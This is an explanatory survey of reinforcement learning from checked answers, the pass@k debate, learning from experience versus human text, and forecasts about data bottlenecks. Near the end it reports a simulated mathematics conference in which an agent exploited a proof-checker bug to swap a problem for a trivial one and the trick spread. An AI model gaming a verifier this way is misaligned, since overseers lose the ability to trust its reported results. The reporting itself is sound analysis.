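Developers can use a verifier repeatedly instead of filtering a model's answers once. After each round of reinforcement learning on the checked answers, the updated model writes the next batch. OpenAI used this method for its o1 model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own version in January 2025. Researchers still disagree about whether the method teaches a model anything new or only brings out what it had already learned from text.

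### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from checked answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its working.
2. A program compares each final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
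3. The program scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive scores, and lowers it for those with negative scores.

The score of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is its reward and the average covers all 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero. (The model also earned a reward for separating its working from its answer, and a limit on each update kept it from changing too abruptly.)

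DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to each question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its written reasoning grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it sample solutions that did so.

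People still supplied a great deal of the training material. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including some pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. DeepSeek-R1, the model the company released for general use, had more human help, including sample solutions that annotators had edited to make them readable.

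DeepSeek-R1-Zero beat the average human competitor on the AIME, but people had already solved every problem on it. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the model's performance to its base model, which was trained on a lot of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could select and strengthen.

### Pass@k

A model that gets an answer right once in a hundred tries will look incapable if researchers test it once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

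pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | Almost 100% |

Training that raises a model's chance of success per try from 1% to 60% looks like a new ability when the model gets one try (k = 1), but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 tries (k = 256) by less than 8 percentage points. Training that raises the chance per try from one in a million to 60% makes a large difference at both values of k.

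Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of tries. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60%, but the model then uses the method needed for the second so rarely that it solves that problem only once in 10,000 tries. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to about 51%.

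### The evidence that training narrows a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mainly using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming tasks and two of questions about images. For programming and images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

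The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

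Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
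| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that current training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They attributed this to the model learning only from answers it writes itself. Nearly all of these answers follow patterns from its earlier training, and one that doesn't is more likely to be nonsense than a better method. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, whereas a language model chooses among a huge number of possible texts.

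Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, extended the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested (k). In these experiments, imitation added new abilities while reinforcement learning did not, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

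The crossing of the curves is well documented, but the data do not establish the stronger conclusion. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, so part of the decline may come from overfitting. The losses were also small at first. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems. In a listed range of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

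### Lucky answers and longer training

A high k also gives luck more chances. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so somebody who picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete working. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try only if both the working and the answer are right. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the working a model writes before its answer.)

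Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

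Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the working. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts have sound working. Attempts with sound working reach the right answer 90% of the time, and those with flawed working reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under DeepSeek's scoring formula, an attempt with sound working scores about +1.46 on average, and one with flawed working scores about −0.36. Training therefore favors sound working even though the verifier checks only the final answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails on questions where a faulty shortcut usually gives the right answer. When they repeated the training themselves, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its working was still flawed.

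Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the working behind their base model's right answers to the hardest AIME problems it could solve, leaving out problems that were easy to guess. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was sound. They also found the crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. Six problems is a small sample, however. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but they used another language model for most of the checking. Although they had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its verdicts by hand, it might still have accepted the trained model's solutions more readily because their working was tidier.

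A model's written reasoning can point clearly to an answer without having influenced the model's choice of it. Experiments in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggest that rewarding correct answers is not enough to prevent this. CoT-Pass@K can show that a model writes sound solutions more often, but not that the model relied on them to choose its answers.

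Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia objected in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Accuracy on a single try rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles. On Boxnet, a planning puzzle that was not in the training set, the original model failed no matter how many times the researchers sampled it, while the trained model often succeeded.

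Yue and colleagues had not found this kind of result, but it does not refute their measurements. The improvement was greatest where the original model was weakest, and as Wen and colleagues note, Liu's team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. The original model was also not a base model, because it had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills covered heavily in the model's earlier training text, such as contest mathematics, and adds more on unfamiliar puzzles.

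### New combinations of old skills

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving small tasks the model can already solve until long chains of them become possible. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is only 0.26%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time.

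The model would almost never earn a reward on the five-step problem at first. But it would solve a problem with only two of the steps 1% of the time, so a group of 16 answers would include a correct one about 15% of the time. Training on these shorter problems could make the model better at each step and make the longer problems solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for such a curriculum and states a clear test: problems unsolved before training should become solvable with the same large number of tries. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of choosing which steps to combine, which may be the hardest part.

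Controlled studies can test this more directly because their designers know what a model has seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) uses invented biographies and two skills, recalling a fact from training and using a new fact from the prompt. A question might introduce Tom, say that he works for the same company as Ana, and require the model to recall from training where Ana works. Models that imitated sample solutions to such combined questions scored 90% on familiar facts and patterns of reasoning but only 18% on new ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on new combinations, but only if they had first mastered each skill separately through imitation.

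Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 10 as (7 − 5) × (2 + 3). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and could build expressions with new structures. They first mastered balanced expressions, whose two halves are equally complex, as in the example above. They still struggled with expressions that nest to the right, such as 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)), perhaps because a model that writes from left to right must write the 7 before working out the rest.

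*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary mathematics problems. It trained models on problems made by joining two problems together, then tested them on problems made by joining three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy on the test, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78% and 58%. These averages come from eight tries per problem. They show that training on joined problems made the models more reliable on longer ones, but not that the models would have failed without it if given many more tries.

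Imitation seems worse at teaching this kind of recombination. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), models trained on sample answers often reused familiar structures when they faced a new combination, while rewarding the final output improved their performance. These studies support the middle position that reinforcement learning can produce combinations a model would hardly ever have written before, but depends on earlier training for the parts.

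### Absolute Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no human solutions but still needed tens of thousands of problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the problems as well. Their model writes its own programming exercises and then tries to solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part missing:

- The model sees a program and an input, and predicts the output.
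- It sees a program and an output, and looks for an input that produces it.
- It sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that connects them.

For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to predict the output for 6, find an input that gives 13, or work out the rule from a few pairs of numbers.

A code executor, here software that runs Python programs, takes the place of an answer key. It runs each proposed program to check that it works, runs it again to check that the output stays the same, and records that output as the correct answer. It also checks the model's solutions. If the task is to find an input, the executor accepts any input that produces the required output, even if it differs from the one the model chose when it wrote the exercise.

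The model also needs a reason to write useful exercises. It attempts each one several times, and the reward for having proposed it is

0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds; otherwise 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

An exercise that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in 6 earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, though the formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the model solves just once. It does discourage trivial or impossible exercises, as self-play in Go does automatically.

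The researchers started their model with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for programming then improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it had practiced only on code. Its overall average rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best similar model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

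A general 7-billion-parameter model scored only 1.4 points lower when it was trained to solve exercises but not to write them. The method raised a Llama model's score by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from training on human-written mathematics problems.

The "zero" in the name means that people supplied none of the problems or answers used in reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from human text and code, and people had designed Python and the three types of exercise. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on a single try, so their results do not show whether the model could solve any problem that its base model could not solve in 256 tries. The experiment shows that this kind of training can work without problems written by people, at least where a program can check the answers.

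### What "already in the base model" can mean

A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a literal sense every proof and program is "already in" it. In the same sense, every game of Go was already in AlphaGo Zero before training, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play. If it had picked each move at random from 250 options, its chance of playing any particular 200-move game, including a masterpiece, would have been about one in 10⁴⁸⁰.

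Yue and colleagues recognize this problem and limit their claim to practical numbers of tries, such as 128 or 1,024. This limit makes the claim useful to developers, who may do as well by sampling the base model many times as by training it. But they need a verifier to pick out the right answers. Somebody who asks for medical advice and gets 256 different answers, of which two or three are right, can't tell which ones to trust. For that person, an improvement from 1% to 60% on the first try would turn a useless model into a helpful one.

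*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. It alters how a base model answers hard competition problems to find where the trained model's advantage arises. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", attributes the advantage to a small number of choices. A few choices can greatly affect how often a model solves a problem. If a solution depends on three of them and the base model makes each correctly 1% of the time, it will find the solution about once in a million tries, even if the other steps are routine.

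The limit that Yue and colleagues describe is also different from the limit of human knowledge. A base model can write a correct proof that no person has written, and a proof checker could verify it without any reinforcement learning. If the model does so once in 100,000 tries, a laboratory that runs a million tries will almost certainly find the proof. If training raised the model's score on familiar problems but made this proof a thousand times rarer, the chance of finding it in a million tries would fall to about 1%.

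## The dispute over learning from experience instead of from people, 2025 to 2026

The models in these experiments all learned from human text before they learned from rewards. In April 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that rewards would become more important than human text, and that agents would soon learn mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. They think imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they doubt that it can produce superhuman intelligence in fields such as mathematics and science, because existing text does not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

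### What Silver and Sutton propose

Silver and Sutton's first proposal is to give agents a continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years, as a person's does. A chatbot usually handles one conversation and carries little over to the next. With a longer stream, a health assistant connected to a user's watch could suggest a change of routine in March and learn by June whether the user was sleeping better.

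They also want agents to do more than exchange text with a user. An agent could run code, operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard that people use, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The third proposal, on rewards, matters most to the question of whether human input limits machine learning. In preference tuning, a person rates a model's answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits the model, because it cannot earn a reward for an idea that is better than the rater realizes. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, applies the argument to AlphaGo's move 37. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, so human raters might have rated it poorly.

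Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which depend on an action's consequences. People can still supply these rewards by reporting the consequences they experience. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but a chef who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will fail does not. Only a grounded reward can favor a recipe that every chef would have rejected.

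Somebody still has to decide which consequences to reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. An agent rewarded for a lower resting heart rate might recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the formula over time based on the user's satisfaction, though they admit that this does not guarantee a perfect match with what the user wants. The system therefore still relies on human judgement, but a little of it can guide a large amount of learning.

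Finally, they expect agents to stop reasoning only in human language. They think English is unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and an agent that learned how to think by trial and error might find a better one. They also want agents to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions, much as MuZero did for games. They acknowledge that such agents may be harder for people to interpret.

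Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows that a program with a reliable verifier can go far beyond its human examples through practice. It is weaker evidence that a program can do without those examples. Kahn attributes that position to "purists such as Silver", who want AI to discard human knowledge and start from first principles.

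### A model raised among people who believe the Earth is flat

Silver has also argued that a model raised among people who believe the Earth is flat would share their belief unless it could test it against the world. In their paper, he and Sutton similarly write that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They conclude that without contact with the world, even a sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

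But people can believe that the Earth is flat and still write down observations that show otherwise. Sailors might record that a departing ship's hull disappears before its mast, and travelers might record seeing new stars as they go south.

Such records can settle the question only if people recorded the right observations. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes estimated the Earth's size from the height of the Sun at noon on the longest day of the year. The Sun was directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt but about 7.2° from overhead at Alexandria. A flat Earth explains these two facts equally well if the Sun is only about eight times as high as the distance between the cities. Even an ideal reader could not decide between the two theories without a further record that distinguishes them, such as one from five times as far north of Syene as Alexandria is, near the latitude of modern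 Saint Petersburg. The Sun should be 36° from overhead there if the Earth is round, but only about 32° if it is flat.

A second difficulty favors Silver. A model trained to predict this society's text has to predict both its astronomical tables and its statements that the Earth is flat. It might use a round Earth to predict the tables and still answer "flat" when asked, because that is what the writers would have said. To change the answer, developers would have to reward the model for being right about the Sun instead of for agreeing with the writers. They could do so with old measurements held back from training, without sending anyone to sea for new ones.

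The example therefore shows that an imitator will tend to repeat a false belief, but it doesn't rule out a model learning the truth from text written by people who hold that belief.

### Sutton and LeCun

Sutton's position is stronger than the joint paper's. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said there is "no ground truth" in the way language models learn, and that the method that scales is to try things and see what works. According to Web Directions' summary of the interview, *Richard Sutton*, his reason is that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no substantive goal that would make one action right and another wrong.

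This fairly describes a base model, except that some of its training text reports what happened, such as experimental results. It does not fit models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward for code depended on a consequence, whether the code passed tests, regardless of what a person would have said. Sutton's criticism applies better to what happens after training. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, so the weights do not change if the model's advice ruins somebody's garden.

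In October 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed extended the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They called synthetic data "a big mistake" and defended what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation that the agent has to keep updating. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new material, but Sutton considers this "totally curable". He also estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though no existing measure could confirm this.

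The big world hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn after release, but a less convincing one against all synthetic data. A simulated city will always leave out something that matters to a real driver, but a theorem that a proof checker has accepted remains true however complicated the world is. Even a simulator with errors can still be useful. Pilots, for example, train in flight simulators before they practice in real aircraft.

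Yann LeCun also thinks text is too narrow a source, but he wants systems to learn mainly from perception. In support, he calculates that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, if the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second. That is about twice the size of the text used to train Llama 3. But much of this visual data is repetitive, since one moment usually looks like the next, and children born blind also learn how objects behave. Byte counts are therefore a poor measure of how much either source can teach.

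LeCun's more important argument is that people never write down most of what they know about the physical world, such as how a full cup behaves when tilted. He proposes systems that watch video and predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, because details like the exact movement of leaves in the wind are unpredictable and rarely matter. Such a system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, has only a small part in this design, and in 2016 LeCun compared it to the cherry on a cake.

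His approach could avoid the limits of human concepts, because a video can contain patterns that nobody has described. But watching is sometimes not enough to identify a cause. Someone who has only seen barometers fall before storms cannot be sure that pushing the needle down won't bring rain, but Silver and Sutton's agents could test this by pushing it.

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue his ideas, Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, and LeCun founded AMI Labs. Silver's company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*, but has yet to show that its method works outside games.

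### Why start from human text

According to The Decoder, many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models. The best argument for their view is that learning by trial and error alone can take too many attempts. For example, an agent booking a flight on a website might need 20 clicks, with 50 things to click on at each step. If it clicks at random, it will succeed about once in 10³⁴ attempts and almost certainly never earn a reward. If it has learned enough about websites from human text to choose correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed in about 1% of attempts, which is enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

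AlphaStar needed human games for much the same reason. Silver and Sutton accept that strong prior knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration. They see this as a loss as well as a gain, because researchers then neglected exploration methods that could lead agents to behavior unlike anything people do.

Some mistakes are too damaging to make even once. Physics World reports an example from the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. A program could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but a mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Training such a program would therefore require a simulator or records of human operators, both sources that Sutton distrusts.

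Language models also get much of their training from reinforcement learning already. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much compute as the first stage or more. This weakens Kahn's argument that reinforcement learning in language models ultimately rests on human preferences, which is true of preference tuning but not of training where a program checks the answers.

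The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Both want agents to learn from consequences, but they disagree about whether starting from human text helps an agent or leaves it with habits it can never lose. There is experimental evidence for each view. AlphaGo Master started from human games and went on to play better than people, while the language models that Yue and colleagues tested solved a narrower range of problems after reinforcement learning. Go is small enough for a program to lose human habits through practice, but no comparable experiment exists for language.

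### The abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised, lists seven things that could slow progress beyond human level. Four are mainly about resources, methods and politics: the cost of chips and energy, possible limits of neural networks, the tendency of research to get harder, and deliberate slowdowns. The other three are a shortage of data, the abstraction barrier, and the difficulty of evaluating systems that outperform people. Genewein and colleagues do not predict which will matter.

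The abstraction barrier is the closest of these to Silver's argument. Genewein and colleagues write that current models have no mechanism for discovering a concept like "force" from scratch. People extracted such concepts from what they saw and felt, tested them over centuries, and wrote down the results, which models then learn. If models can only learn concepts this way, their advantage over people may come entirely from speed and memory. Rapidly rising test scores would then show that models have mastered questions that people know how to ask and check.

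Lerchner bases the hypothesis on the philosophical claim that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. AlphaZero offers a partial test. It learned, by computation alone, combinations of chess ideas that were new to world champions, though people had already supplied the symbols it used, such as squares, pieces and legal moves. The result is evidence that computation can discover new concepts within a given set of symbols, but it doesn't show whether a program can find the right symbols in raw data from cameras and instruments.

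The report's thought experiment, about a model that has read only pre-Newtonian science, shows less than it seems to. The model probably would not arrive at general relativity, but neither would a person with the same library. Newton published his laws in 1687, and Einstein completed his theory in 1915, after more than two centuries of work by many scientists with new instruments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take one step that a scientist of the time took, given the measurements that scientist had.

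Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways past the barrier. Large groups of human-level systems might achieve superhuman results together, even if no member could form a new concept. Alternatively, systems could learn concepts directly from sensor data and test them by experiment. Faster computers do not speed up chemical reactions or living things, so if progress depends on such tests, it can go no faster than experimental science. Silver and Sutton make the same observation about drug trials and consider this limit a possible safety benefit.

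### Two forecasts about data

The same disagreement underlies two forecasts from 2026 about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The first comes from Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He imagines the following sequence:

1. AI systems become as productive at AI research as a company's human staff, mostly through larger versions of today's training.
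2. They improve AI software faster and faster inside a data center. This does not require ever more data, because better software gets the same ability from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.
3. They find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.
4. Companies apply it to ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would collect over 300 years of experience.

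Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn most work within a year of the second stage.

Transformer presented the opposing forecast in July 2026. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the sequence would move so quickly, because AI research itself consists of many skills that people learn on the job, such as judging which experiments are worth running, managing enormous computing clusters and manufacturing chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, gathering enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects many such delays to add several years to the process.

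Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, adds that the work depends on scarce experts. To build tasks that teach a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, he needs people who are very good at writing such attacks. Synthetic data may not make up for the shortage of experts, because a model must already understand a messy workplace to simulate it well.

Neither forecast predicts a permanent ceiling at the human level, and Davidson concedes more than the title of his report suggests. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the first stage, and he expects two further slowdowns in the second. The first is that developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, which stops working once AI is better than the experts. He calls the other a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand current methods from millions of tutorials,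 discussions and programs. A method newly invented by an AI system would have no such material, and a few papers about it would not be enough for a model that learns slowly.

Davidson argues that these handicaps would delay acceleration without preventing it, because they are about equally large at every step. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the multiplier grows by half each time, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, all three take 18 months. Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant because every new method has no literature when it first appears.

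The handicap could grow if answers become harder to check. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. People can easily recognize a flaw like this when they understand the original problem, but they will catch fewer such flaws as systems outperform them by wider margins.

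The forecasts differ mainly in whether they assume that skill in checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Davidson accepts that a trained network transfers badly; one that has mastered chess, for example, can't play Go. But the same learning algorithm can master both games, as AlphaZero's did, and he expects an efficient algorithm developed on code and mathematics to work for law or factory jobs too. He also cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers developed for text and later used for images and robot control. His other example is the human brain, which evolved among hunters and can learn string theory.

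These examples show that learning algorithms can transfer, but they are less convincing evidence that the algorithms learn efficiently in a new field. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. The transformer worked on images but needed a great many of them to learn from. The brain does learn efficiently in new fields, but evolution shaped it in the physical world before it took on abstract work. Davidson's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from digital tasks to physical ones, which Brooks would have considered harder.

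Davidson suggests that developers could check this by designing a learning method on code and mathematics, then seeing how quickly it learns an online game, specialist accounting software or an outdated government computer system. If it learned these quickly, transfer to the physical world would be more plausible, and he thinks companies would keep revising the method until it did. Success would answer doubts about efficiency but not Reed's other objection, that some of the data does not exist. Transformer's example is running a company successfully for decades, where the outcome takes that long to observe.

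A different obstacle might matter more than data. Some improvements to AI software, including the transformer, help only in large training runs, so systems limited to small experiments might miss them. Davidson discussed this with his colleague James Tillman in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November. He said it could plausibly prevent progress from accelerating, but he classifies it as a shortage of compute and still thought that a lack of data would not stop the process. According to the episode's summary, AI companies have the measurements that could settle such questions but have not published them.

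## Measures that count data, actions and energy, 2025 to 2026

Davidson's forecast depends on AI systems finding a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It assumes that today's algorithms need far more. The Legg-Hutter score can hide this difference because it counts only results. Chollet's 2019 measure also counts prior knowledge and experience, but nobody can calculate it for a real system. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed simpler measures that compare a system's results with its use of a single resource, such as training data, actions, search or energy. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run his tests, similarly describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

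### Words heard and tokens read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The most advanced language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but his figures give a factor of 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million only at 200 trillion.

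Patel finds similar gaps outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

Models also need a lot of data for each skill they learn after initial training. Patel describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write sample answers and grading rules, even for tasks like polishing a Word document. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do it once or twice. He concludes that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that they may not have become much better at learning from each example.

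### What a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from the same text. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that today's leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, a model 20 times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

Patel replies with the Chinchilla law, which adds a model-size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β, to a fixed floor. He says that even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed for the same penalty by a factor of only about 10. He does not show the calculation, but it is short:

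1. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger can read about 1% less text. At the best split between size and text, this exchange leaves the penalty unchanged. That requires α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to equal the old total, which means that a smaller amount of text, D′, is enough: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
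4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of about 8.5, and with those from the 2024 replication by about 7. The factor does not depend on A, B or the size of the original model. A model that now needs 20 trillion tokens would still need more than 2 trillion, over 10,000 times what a person takes in.

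The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. A model with a higher ratio has more to gain from added parameters. At five times the best ratio, the saving rises to a factor of about 20, which is still far too small to close the gap.

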